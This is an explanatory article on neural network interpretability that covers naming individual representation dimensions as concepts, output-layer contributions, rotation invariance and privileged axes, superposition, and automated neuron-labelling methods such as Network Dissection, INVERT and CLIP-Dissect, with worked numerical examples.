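# Can single dimensions of a neural network's representation be named as concepts, and do the names explain its outputs?

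## What are the two ways of interpreting a representation?

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a list of numbers called a *representation*, and computes its answer from that list. Nobody chooses what the numbers stand for. Training adjusts the network until its answers come out right, and the numbers end up tracking whatever helped produce those answers. A network may therefore sort photographs very accurately even though its designers cannot tell what the 300th number in the list measures. Interpretability research tries to work out what these numbers mean.

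There are two natural ways to interpret a representation. One is to name each number in the representation. People look for the inputs that make the number high, and if those inputs all show feathers, they name it "feathers". The other is to follow the arithmetic from the numbers to the answer and see how much each number affects it. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "interpreting the representation", but a person can do either without the other.

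### The encoder and the output layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, describe a deep network as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The feature extractor, or *encoder*, comprises every layer but the last. It takes an input x and produces a vector h = (h_1, h_2, …, h_d), where d may be a few hundred or several thousand. The decision layer, or *output layer*, has a weight vector w_c and a constant b_c for each class c that the network can output, and it computes a score for the class:

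z_c = w_c · h + b_c

The dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The score z_c is the *logit* of class c. A dimension's *contribution* to a class is its weight for that class times its activation, w_ck × h_k, so a logit is the sum of the contributions plus the constant. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It preserves their order, and adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so a prediction depends only on the differences between logits.

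Nearly all the complexity is in the encoder, which applies many nonlinear steps. The output layer's arithmetic is simple enough to check with a pocket calculator, but there is a lot of it. ResNet-50, the image classifier that Wong and colleagues studied, has 2,048 numbers in h, and each has a weight for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Because that makes about two million weights, they replaced the output layer with a sparse one that keeps only a few weights per class.

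### Terms

A *dimension* is one coordinate of h, in the axes in which the network computes it, and its value on a given input is its *activation*. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) use *neuron* only for a dimension whose value comes after an element-wise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each number separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In an image network, a neuron is one channel of a layer, meaning a single learned filter with its responses across the image. A *direction* is any weighted combination of dimensions, such as 0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2, and a single dimension is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Network Dissection* (2017), an early study of concepts in image networks, tested whether single dimensions deserve names more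 than other directions do by rotating the axes.

Definitions of *concept* vary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines it as "a coherent unit of meaning that a human recognizes". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define it more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays identifiable across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Under the broader definition, a dimension could track a concept perfectly and still be impossible to name. Naming requires the narrower sense, a property that people can recognise and put into words. A *label* is the word or description that someone assigns to a dimension as a hypothesis, which can be wrong.

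A label can also be partly right. A dimension is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts and *monosemantic* if it responds to one. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, calling a dimension polysemantic only if its activation is large for two distinct concepts and intervening on it changes the model's behaviour in connection with both. If a dimension is high for both feathers and bicycle spokes, "feathers" correctly labels some of its inputs, but a researcher who looked only at pictures of birds would never find out about the spokes.

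An explanation's *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the model computes. Its *simulatability* is how well a person who has the explanation can predict the model's output. The output need not be correct, as Wong and colleagues note, so a good explanation of a bad classifier lets people predict its mistakes. Both qualities differ from plausibility. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) discusses a system in which one model selects actions in a game and a separate model, trained to match human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. Its explanations can be believable and still fail to describe how the first model selects its moves.

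### Two functions to explain

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, distinguish the two notions precisely by splitting the network at the layer that contains the unit of interest. A unit can be a neuron, a direction or any other single number that depends on the input. An *input-based* explanation approximates in words the function below the split, from the input to the unit's activation. It should tell a reader which inputs make the activation high and which do not. An *output-based* explanation approximates the function above the split, from the unit's activation to the network's output, with the other units left unchanged.

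For the final representation, the function above the cut is linear. Increasing h_k by one adds w_ck to the logit of class c, regardless of the photograph or the values of the other dimensions. Units in earlier layers generally have no such constant effect, because later nonlinear steps make the effect of one unit depend on the values of the others.

Knowing one function does not give you the other. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a network can extract a representation of some characteristic of its input without that characteristic influencing the output. A label for such a dimension could be accurate and still explain none of the network's predictions. Conversely, suppose somebody reports that the largest contribution to a prediction was 1.6 and came from dimension 1,407. This describes the output layer faithfully, but a reader cannot connect it with anything in the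 photograph or tell what to expect from the next photograph.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use two hypothetical models to distinguish functional interpretability from representation interpretability. Both models predict a class, such as "cat", from concepts with known meanings, such as whiskers and a tail, together with a side channel of numbers that have no assigned meaning. In the first model, the side channel is a single neuron that already encodes the answer, and a linear layer passes it on. The model has functional interpretability because the weights show exactly how the prediction arises, but the prediction doesn't depend on any named concept. In the second model, the side-channel neuron carries no information, and a neural network replaces the linear layer. This model has representation interpretability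 because its prediction depends only on named concepts, but nobody can see how the network combines them.

Oikarinen and colleagues work on the input side, but they regard output-based explanations as equally important and think an ideal explanation would describe both functions, possibly in different words. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much the two descriptions can differ. A unit in a language model is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, and only the two descriptions together suggest "trade war".

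### A quill and a bottle

For the ImageNet class "quill", the dimensions that Wong and colleagues' sparse output layer relied on seemed to respond to a feather-like texture and to a glass bottle in the background. A toy version with invented numbers has three dimensions. Two have accurate labels, "feathers" and "glass", and the third has no label. The constants b_c are zero.

| Dimension | Activation | Weight for "quill" | Contribution to "quill" | Weight for "bottle" | Contribution to "bottle" |
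|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| feathers | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| glass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| (unnamed) | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| **Logit** | | | **2.0** | | **1.55** |

The network outputs "quill" by a margin of 0.45. If these were the only two classes, softmax would give "quill" a probability of about 61%.

The labels and activations show that the photograph contains feathers and glass, but such a photograph could reasonably be classified as either "quill" or "bottle". The contributions show why "quill" wins. Feathers favour "quill" over "bottle" by 1.4, glass favours "bottle" by 0.7, and the unnamed dimension favours "bottle" by 0.25, which leaves "quill" ahead by 1.4 − 0.7 − 0.25 = 0.45. Glass contributes positively to "quill", but it contributes 0.7 more to "bottle", so "quill" would have won by more without it. It would therefore be wrong to say that the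 network chose "quill" over "bottle" because of the feathers and the glass.

The remaining dimension has no name. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* splits each logit into one contribution per concept and a residual, the part of the prediction that belongs to no concept. For this photograph, the named dimensions contribute 2.1 to the logit for "quill" and the residual is −0.1, which is negligible. But the named dimensions put "quill" ahead of "bottle" by 0.7, and each unit of activation on the unnamed dimension reduces that lead by 0.5. Another photograph with the same feathers and glass, but an activation above 1.4 on the unnamed dimension, would be classified as "bottle", and the labels would not explain why.

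### Decomposability

The demand that each part of a model have its own explanation predates most of this work. Lipton called it *decomposability*, meaning that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. His examples were decision trees in which every node corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150, and linear models in which every weight represents the strength of an association. He distinguished it from simulatability, which in his strict sense means that a person could work through the whole model in reasonable time. A model with ten thousand well-named inputs might be decomposable but too large for a person to work through.

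Decomposability requires the inputs themselves to be individually interpretable, and Lipton notes that this disqualifies some models with heavily engineered or anonymous features. An output layer on top of an encoder takes the dimensions of h as its inputs, and these are anonymous until somebody names them. A linear output layer is therefore not automatically decomposable in Lipton's sense.

He warns that the weights of a linear model can be fragile even when its features have good names. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

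Something similar can happen with the quill. If we ignore the unnamed dimension and suppose that the activation for glass is exactly half the activation for feathers in every training photograph, then weights of 0.8 on feathers and 0.5 on glass give the same logit as weights of 1.05 and 0. With activations of 2.0 and 1.0, for example, both give 2.1. The two output layers therefore give identical results on the training photographs, although glass counts towards "quill" in only one of them. They would differ on a photograph that breaks the ratio, such as one of a feather without any glass. If the feather activation is still 2.0, the first layer gives 1.6 and the second gives 2.1. So a weight describes how one output layer uses a dimension alongside all the others in h, and doesn't measure how closely glass and quills go together in the world.

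### The same parts in a transformer

Most modern language models are transformers, which contain the same parts in a less convenient arrangement. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a vector for each token position, called the *residual stream*, from layer to layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer adds to it twice, through an attention block that brings in information from other positions and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block that transforms each position separately. At the end, the *unembedding matrix* multiplies the residual stream to produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The final state of the residual stream is the h of the earlier picture, and the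 unembedding matrix is its output layer, with possible next tokens in place of classes.

The neurons are somewhere else. Inside an MLP block, one matrix maps the residual stream to a longer vector, typically four times as long. An element-wise nonlinearity then acts on that vector, and a further matrix maps the result back. The values just after the nonlinearity are the MLP activations, and these are the transformer's neurons. Ferrando and colleagues write the block's output as a sum with one term per neuron, the neuron's activation n_u multiplied by a fixed vector v_u. If w_t is the unembedding vector for token t, a neuron in the last layer makes this contribution to the token's logit:

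n_u × (v_u · w_t)

This has the same form as a contribution in the image classifier, with v_u · w_t as the weight. For neurons in earlier layers, the formula gives only the direct effect, because later layers also take the residual stream as input and may strengthen or cancel what the neuron added. Transformers also normalise the residual stream before unembedding it. Elhage and colleagues fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights, which leaves a scaling factor that varies from input to input. This factor is the same for all contributions within one prediction, so it does not change their relative sizes, but raw contributions from different predictions are not directly comparable.

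In ResNet-50, h consists of channel averages computed after a ReLU, and the output layer multiplies the same numbers that people try to name. In a transformer, the MLP activations have what Elhage and colleagues call a *privileged basis*, meaning that the architecture makes features more likely to line up with individual axes, so it makes sense to inspect neurons one by one. But the unembedding matrix applies to the residual stream, which has no such basis. To get both a name and an output weight for the same dimension of a language model, one must either try to name coordinates of the residual stream, which the architecture doesn't make likely to correspond to anything in particular, or name a neuron and compute its weight through two matrices.

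## Are a network's own axes special, or would any direction do?

A representation is a point in a space, and its coordinates depend on the choice of axes. Naming a dimension and computing its contribution both rely on the network's own axes. If the network would work just as well with its axes rotated, a name for dimension 300 might describe only how the network happens to store its numbers.

### Rotating the representation

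Put the weight vectors of all the classes into a matrix W, one per row, so that the logits are Wh plus the constants. Let Q be a rotation matrix and Q^T its transpose, which is the rotation that undoes it. Now replace h by Qh and W by WQ^T. The logits become

(WQ^T)(Qh) = W(Q^TQ)h = Wh

so no logit changes on any input. Papageorgiou (2026), in *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints*, proves this for models that learn a vector for each value of a categorical variable, and advises against reading meaning into the individual coordinates of those vectors.

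For example, suppose h = (2, 1), where the first dimension tracks feathers and the second tracks glass, and class A has the weights w_A = (1, 0). The table shows what happens when h and w_A turn clockwise together.

| Rotation | Activations | Weights for A | Contributions to A | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 45° | (2.12, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
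| 26.6° | (2.24, 0) | (0.89, −0.45) | (2, 0) | 2 |

In the original axes, feathers contribute 2 to the logit and glass contributes 0. After the 45-degree rotation, the first dimension mixes feathers and glass equally, the second measures glass minus feathers, and the contributions are 1.5 and 0.5. After the 26.6-degree rotation, the contributions are 2 and 0 again, but the dimension that contributes 2 now mixes two parts feathers with one part glass. An explanation that lists each dimension's contribution therefore depends on the choice of axes, just as the names do.

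Other changes, such as reordering the dimensions or doubling one dimension's activations and halving its weights, leave each dimension's contributions the same. Papageorgiou notes that any invertible linear map of the representation preserves the predictions if the output weights change to match. He restricts his proof to rotations and reflections because they also preserve lengths and angles.

### What the predictions determine

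Even with the axes fixed, different output weights can give the same probabilities. Adding the same vector v to every class's weights adds v · h to every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a second class, B, has weights w_B = (0, 1), the logits are 2 and 1 and A has a probability of 73%. Adding (0, −3) to both weight vectors changes the logits to −1 and −2 but leaves A's probability at 73%. The contribution of glass to A changes from 0 to −3, while its contribution to A's lead over B stays at −1. Only differences between the classes' weights are meaningful. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) choose one version of the weights by subtracting the average weight vector from every class's weights.

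A network's predictions constrain its representation to some extent. In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) studied models that compute a vector f(x) for the input and a vector g(y) for each possible output, then turn the dot products f(x) · g(y) into probabilities with softmax. These include ordinary classifiers, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3. They proved that if two such models with M-dimensional representations give the same probabilities, their input vectors are related by f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A.

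The proof is short. Since the models agree, they give the same ratio between the probabilities of any two outputs a and b. Taking logarithms removes the softmax denominator and leaves

(g′(a) − g′(b)) · f′(x) = (g(a) − g(b)) · f(x)

Each pair of outputs gives one such linear equation. If M pairs have difference vectors that are linearly independent in both models, the equations have a unique solution, in which f′(x) is a fixed matrix times f(x). Roeder and colleagues also trained a word-embedding model with two-dimensional representations twice on the same text. The two sets of points looked different, but a linear transformation mapped one onto the other.

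So identical predictions guarantee only that the two representations are the same up to a linear map. The map A may mix every dimension with every other, so a coordinate that tracks feathers in one model may have no single counterpart in the other. Even this guarantee requires M independent differences between class weights, and therefore at least M + 1 classes. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary has enough. ResNet-50 has 2,048 dimensions but only 1,000 classes, whose weights differ in at most 999 independent directions. Its representation could therefore change in at least 1,049 directions without affecting any probability.

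Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* that Roeder and colleagues' theorem relates two learned representations to each other. Their own result relates a learned representation to the true factors behind the data. In their model, each class has a centre on a sphere, its examples scatter around that centre, and an unknown function turns every point on the sphere into an input. A classifier trained to the optimum then recovers the coordinates of the point behind each input, but again only up to a linear map.

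### What can fix the axes

The output layer works equally well in any axes, but the layers before it may not. The effect of an element-wise nonlinearity such as ReLU depends on the choice of axes. ReLU leaves the point (2, 1) unchanged. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same point is (2.12, −0.71), which ReLU changes to (2.12, 0). In the original axes, that result is (1.5, 1.5). A rotation before a ReLU therefore changes what the network computes, and the next layer generally cannot undo the change. This dependence on axes gives neurons a privileged basis.

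A network's special directions need not be its coordinate axes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) treats the axes as one common example of a privileged basis, a set of special directions that depends on the functions the designer chose. *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025) examined autoencoders, networks trained to reproduce their input, in which every component except the activation function treated all directions alike. It traced both the alignment with axes and the emergence of neurons that each respond to one thing to activation functions that favour some directions. On this evidence, axis alignment results from a design choice, not an inherent tendency of deep learning.

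Yamins and Nayebi (2026) proved in *Contravariance Theory* that nonlinearities can make independently trained networks end up with the same axes. Suppose that, at each of two adjacent layers, an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's values before the nonlinearity into the other's. A ReLU puts a kink in the network's response wherever its input crosses zero, and an invertible affine map cannot smooth a kink away. The kinks in the two networks must therefore coincide, so each unit in the first network whose kink affects the next layer must match a single unit in the second, up to scale. If a layer has 100 units and no network of that design can solve the task using fewer than 60 of them, at least 60% of the layer's axes must match.

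Harder tasks need more units, which forces more agreement between networks. Real networks never agree exactly up to an affine map, so Yamins and Nayebi derive approximate versions of the result for them. The theorem is about whether axes recur, and an axis could recur in every network without corresponding to anything that people have a word for.

### When a neuron tracks one variable

Zhou and Klindt prove theorems about what the axes track. They assume that n hidden variables, or *latents*, determine each input through an invertible function, and that the true class probabilities are softmax(W*z), where z is the vector of latents. The number of independent combinations of latents that affect the class is n′, the rank of W* after subtracting the average row from each row. They also assume that the network's representation has m dimensions, that its output layer is linear, and that training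 reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

| Number of dimensions | Main further assumptions | Best representation |
|---|---|---|
| m ≥ n′ | none | a linear mixture of latents, plus a part that has no effect on the output |
| m < n′ | latents vary continuously over a region | generally a nonlinear function of the latents |
| m = n = n′ | non-negative latents and activations, and an energy cost | one latent per neuron, up to order and scale |
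| m ≥ n′, with n possibly larger than m | few latents active at once | a linear mixture from which every latent is recoverable |

The one-latent-per-neuron result has the most demanding assumptions. The class must come first and determine the distribution of the latents, as when somebody thinks of a digit and then draws it. Within a class, the latents must be independent and exponentially distributed. All classes must be equally common and have the same entropy, a measure of how spread out their latents are. The activations must be non-negative and have a fixed variance within each class. Among the networks with the lowest loss, the result applies only to the one with the least energy, meaning the smallest average sum of squared activations.

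An example with two latents shows why these conditions favour neurons that each follow a single latent. The two latents are independent and exponentially distributed, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A neuron that subtracts one from the other would sometimes be negative, which the theorem rules out. A neuron can add them and divide the sum by √2 to keep the variance at 1, but its mean is then √2 and its energy (average squared activation) is 1 + 2 = 3. A neuron that follows one latent has the same variance but an energy of only 1 + 1 = 2.

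In simulations with m = n′, Zhou and Klindt trained networks on two kinds of latents, with and without a final ReLU. Every version recovered the latents almost perfectly up to a linear map. Only the networks with a ReLU and sparse, non-negative latents learned to represent one latent per neuron. This alignment emerged slowly, but weight decay, a penalty on large weights, sped it up considerably. It held under moderate violations of several assumptions but deteriorated substantially when the latents could be negative.

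The networks discussed so far don't satisfy the conditions for one latent per neuron. ResNet-50's representation is non-negative, but it has more than twice as many dimensions as exact capacity allows. The final residual stream of a transformer can take negative values. The theorem shows that neurons devoted to single variables can be the optimal solution to a classification task, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular dimension of these models represents a single variable. Zhou and Klindt regard the existence of a true set of sparse latents as the largest gap between their theory and real data.

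They tested real networks indirectly, by checking whether neurons with more selective responses are more likely to have a close match in another network, as expected if both networks have recovered the same latents. The correlation was positive in all twelve comparisons among four image networks, and weaker in three language models. It was also positive between the visual cortices of two macaques (0.16 and 0.14, depending on the direction of comparison), but neither value was statistically significant.

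### Superposition

There are often more useful concepts for a network to represent than it has dimensions. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent each concept as its own direction and that these directions overlap, so each dimension contributes to several concepts. This would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic.

Three concepts fit into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the representation is (1, 0). Its dot product with the first direction is 1 and with each of the others −0.5, so setting negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. When all three concepts are present equally, the vectors cancel and the representation is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Representing more concepts than there are dimensions, called superposition, therefore works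 only if few concepts occur together. It also makes the individual dimensions hard to name, since the second dimension, for example, is positive for the second concept, negative for the third and zero for the first.

Zhou and Klindt's sparse recovery theorem gives exact conditions for undoing this kind of packing. It assumes that the latents come first and determine the class, as when somebody labels a photograph, but only through n′ linear measurements. If at most k latents are nonzero at once, and any 2k columns of the measurement matrix are linearly independent, then the learned representation determines every latent, even if there are many more latents than dimensions. In the example with three concepts, any two directions are linearly independent but all three are not, so the guarantee holds only for k = 1.

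Recovering the latents then means searching for the sparsest set that would produce the observed representation. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, a sparse method fitted using the true latents recovered them nearly perfectly, whereas ordinary linear regression could not. A method fitted without them, as sparse autoencoders are on real networks, reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true latents when only one was active at a time, and did markedly worse as more became active. Concepts can therefore still be found under superposition, but in directions other than the axes.

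### Rotation tests in image networks

Early evidence suggested that the axes of image networks were not special. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported no distinction between individual units in the higher layers and random linear combinations of those units. If that were right, a random direction would be as easy to name as a single unit, such as a "lamp" neuron.

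*Network Dissection* tested this on AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. The researchers counted how many distinct concepts matched at least one of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5). A unit matched a concept if the image regions where it was most active overlapped enough with regions labelled with that concept. They then applied a random rotation to the layer's representation and counted again. The number of concepts fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If nameable concepts lay in most directions, the rotation should have changed which concepts the units matched but not how many.

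The rotation does not reduce the network's ability to classify scenes, because the remaining layers can undo it by applying Q^T first. Two representations can therefore support exactly the same predictions even when the dimensions of one match five times as many concepts as those of the other.

A longer paper on the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), compares the best single unit for a concept with the best linear combination from the rotated representation. For heads, the image patches that most activated the combination looked highly consistent, but across the whole dataset the combination overlapped less with labelled heads than the single unit did. Someone who looked only at the top few images could easily have judged the two equally good.

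Later tests measured whether different networks arrive at the same axes, without using a list of concepts. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) compared image classifiers unit by unit while gradually rotating one of them. Rotation worsened the match between networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and between networks with different architectures or training datasets. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found consistent axes between individual brains, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. Human labels can't explain the agreement, since nobody assigned meanings to the artificial networks' axes. Coding along the shared axes also used fewer active neurons and less wiring to the neurons downstream.

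In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the axes help a network do its task. They trained 180 small image classifiers, rewarding some for matching the axes of a reference network and others for avoiding them. The matching networks were more accurate whichever layer the reward applied to, and the gap was wider for deeper layers. However, their measure of alignment reflects the overall geometry of a representation as well as its axes, so some of the networks that avoided the reference may have done worse because they also had to avoid a good geometry.

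### The residual stream of language models

In theory, the axes of a transformer's residual stream shouldn't be special, because every block reads from the stream and writes to it through learned matrices that could absorb a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found otherwise in trained models. In a model with 200 million parameters, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer sometimes took extremely large values. If features pointed in random directions, the coordinates would follow a bell curve, with a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations.

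The researchers ruled out the normalisation step and rounding errors as causes. They also trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the blocks. It performed as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream but appeared in the axes in which the blocks computed. They provisionally concluded that the cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales each weight's update separately and so treats the axes used to store the weights differently from other directions. Caples and Neuhaus also attributed the extreme values to Adam in a follow-up. But an axis with unusually large values need not correspond to any concept.

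de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested for concepts directly, using 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is, they found the residual-stream coordinate that correlated best with it on one set of examples, and measured the correlation on another set. Then they repeated the procedure after random rotations. They did the same with the units of other language models and with brain activity in people reading sentences as the targets.

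On average, the models' own axes did slightly better than random ones for every target. The advantage in correlation ranged from 0.018 for grammar to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people perceive what a word refers to through each sense. The average correlation between matched units in different language models was 0.27 in their own axes and 0.25 after rotation, a small difference that appeared in every pair of models. This advantage was close to zero at the start of training and was still growing at the last checkpoint.

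De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match, and it did better than the original axes for every model and every target. The gap was large for linguistic features, and one rotation shared across all 16 feature tasks did about as well as a separate rotation for each. These models therefore contain a much better set of axes for naming linguistic features than their original ones. Doing better than a random rotation is weak evidence that a coordinate represents a single concept, since a polysemantic coordinate can do so too.

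When de Varda and colleagues fitted linear models to predict the features from the residual stream, a few coordinates also carried more of the total weight in the original axes than in rotated ones. An explanation in terms of weights may therefore be shorter in the original axes, although the researchers fitted these weights rather than taking them from the models' own unembedding matrices.

In image and sound networks, and in the sensory areas of the brain, the original axes come much closer to the best possible ones than they do in language networks. De Varda and colleagues suggest that language may require the same numbers to encode grammar, word meaning and discourse at once, which would leave less room for dimensions devoted to just one of them. They have not tested this explanation.

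## How is a dimension given a name?

People can name a few dimensions by looking through the inputs that activate them, but ResNet-50's final representation has 2,048, too many to name by hand, so researchers have automated the task. An automated method needs candidate names, a way to tell which inputs each name applies to, and a score for how well each name fits the activations. It returns the name with the highest score. Since one name will score highest even when none fits, the method also needs a rule for leaving a dimension unnamed.

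### Overlapping regions

The first of these methods was *Network Dissection*. Its candidate names come from Broden, a collection that merges several sets of labelled images. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though scene and texture labels apply to whole images. Each of the 1,197 concepts has a mask, L_c, which marks where the concept appears in each image. The procedure for a unit k has four steps:

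1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge the unit's activation map, which is coarser than the image, to the size of the concept masks. The regions at or above the threshold form the unit's own mask, M_k.
4. For each concept, count the pixels that the two masks share across all the images, and divide by the number of pixels that at least one of them covers.

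The result is the *intersection over union*:

IoU = Σ|M_k ∩ L_c| / Σ|M_k ∪ L_c|

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit gets the name of the one with the highest IoU.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 400 pixels, a concept's mask covers 600, and they share 200. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 200 = 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800, or 0.25. If each mask instead covers 1,000 pixels and they share only 80, the IoU is 80/1,920, or about 0.042. The unit still passes the 0.04 cut-off, although 92% of its most active region lies outside the concept. Other cut-offs changed how many detectors each network had but not how the networks ranked, so 0.04 works for comparing networks, but passing it is weak evidence that a particular name is right.

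The test can also be too strict. The threshold is set so that a unit's mask covers only about 0.5% of the total image area. If a colour covers more than an eighth of the total image area, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/0.125 = 0.04, even if the unit's whole mask falls on that colour.

The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate the names. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the workers saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of them. The comparison covered only units with a human-written name from an earlier study that raters had accepted. In the last convolutional layer, where 194 of the 256 units met this condition, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic names, and a second group accepted 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer, acceptance of the automatic names was only 37%, compared with 82% for the human-written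 ones. The automatic names did poorly there because Broden's colours and textures didn't match what many of those units respond to.

In any layer, if a unit's real concept is missing from the fixed list of concepts, the unit either goes unnamed or gets the name of something that looks similar. For example, the method matched one unit to "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

### Combining concepts

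Network Dissection also gives each unit a single concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead described each unit with a formula that can join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. It starts with the best single concepts, then repeatedly extends each formula by one concept and keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU. On the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten.

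For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts reached 0.17 and included pitches, tennis courts, volleyball courts and baseball fields, but excluded football fields. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, so the name "bullring" alone would badly mislead people about what else activates it.

Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas for 128 units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while the other 31% included unrelated concepts. The words in a meaningful formula can have little in common. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" described a unit that responds to vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so a person still had to look at the images to work out that name. Other formulas narrowed a concept, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

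They applied the same search to a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using words and parts of speech as the concepts. Some neurons followed crude rules. For example, one was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second did not.

Longer formulas are harder to read, and La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that adding concepts can raise the IoU artificially. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10^14 operations, and proposes a way to find the optimum without searching exhaustively. Even the optimal formula can only use concepts on the list, a restriction that *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations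 for Neuron Alignment* (2025) tries to remove.

### Ranking whole images

Methods based on IoU need images with pixel-level labels and, as *CoSy* (2024) notes, apply mainly to convolutional neurons. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only a label for each whole image. It reduces a unit's response to one number per image, usually the average over all positions, so it works for any kind of unit.

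INVERT scores a name by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a randomly chosen image without it. Suppose two images with feathers produce activations of 5 and 3, and three without feathers produce 4, 1 and 0. The image with feathers has the higher activation in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A name unrelated to the unit would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

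Like Mu and Andreas, Bykov and colleagues searched for formulas. They found that the highest AUC usually went to a single narrow class, so they added a setting for the minimum share of images that a name must cover. For one neuron in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, different minimums gave these names:

| Name | Share of images covered | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
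| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

The first of these names is more precise and the last is more general, so the right choice for the neuron depends on what the name is for.

The AUC can also be used to test whether the unit's activations really differ between images with and without the concept. This test can rule out a bad name that someone proposed in advance, but passing it is weaker evidence for a name found by searching through many labels. This study's ImageNet labels included 1,000 classes and 473 broader categories, so even for a neuron unrelated to any of them, about 74 single labels would pass at the usual 5% level by chance.

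### Letting another model judge the images

INVERT still depends on people having labelled the images with the right concepts. MILAN, a method from 2022, avoided a fixed list of concepts by training a captioning network on people's descriptions of the images that most activated various neurons. The network could then describe any neuron, but it still depended on people to supply the training descriptions.

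*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) uses CLIP instead of human labels for neurons or images. CLIP is a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors. It is trained to make the vectors of an image and its caption similar, so the dot product of an image's vector and a word's vector indicates how well the word fits the image.

CLIP-Dissect takes as input the network to interpret, any set of images, and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It first computes how well each word fits each image. Then it records a neuron's average activation on each image and names the neuron with the word whose pattern of fit across the images best matches those activations.

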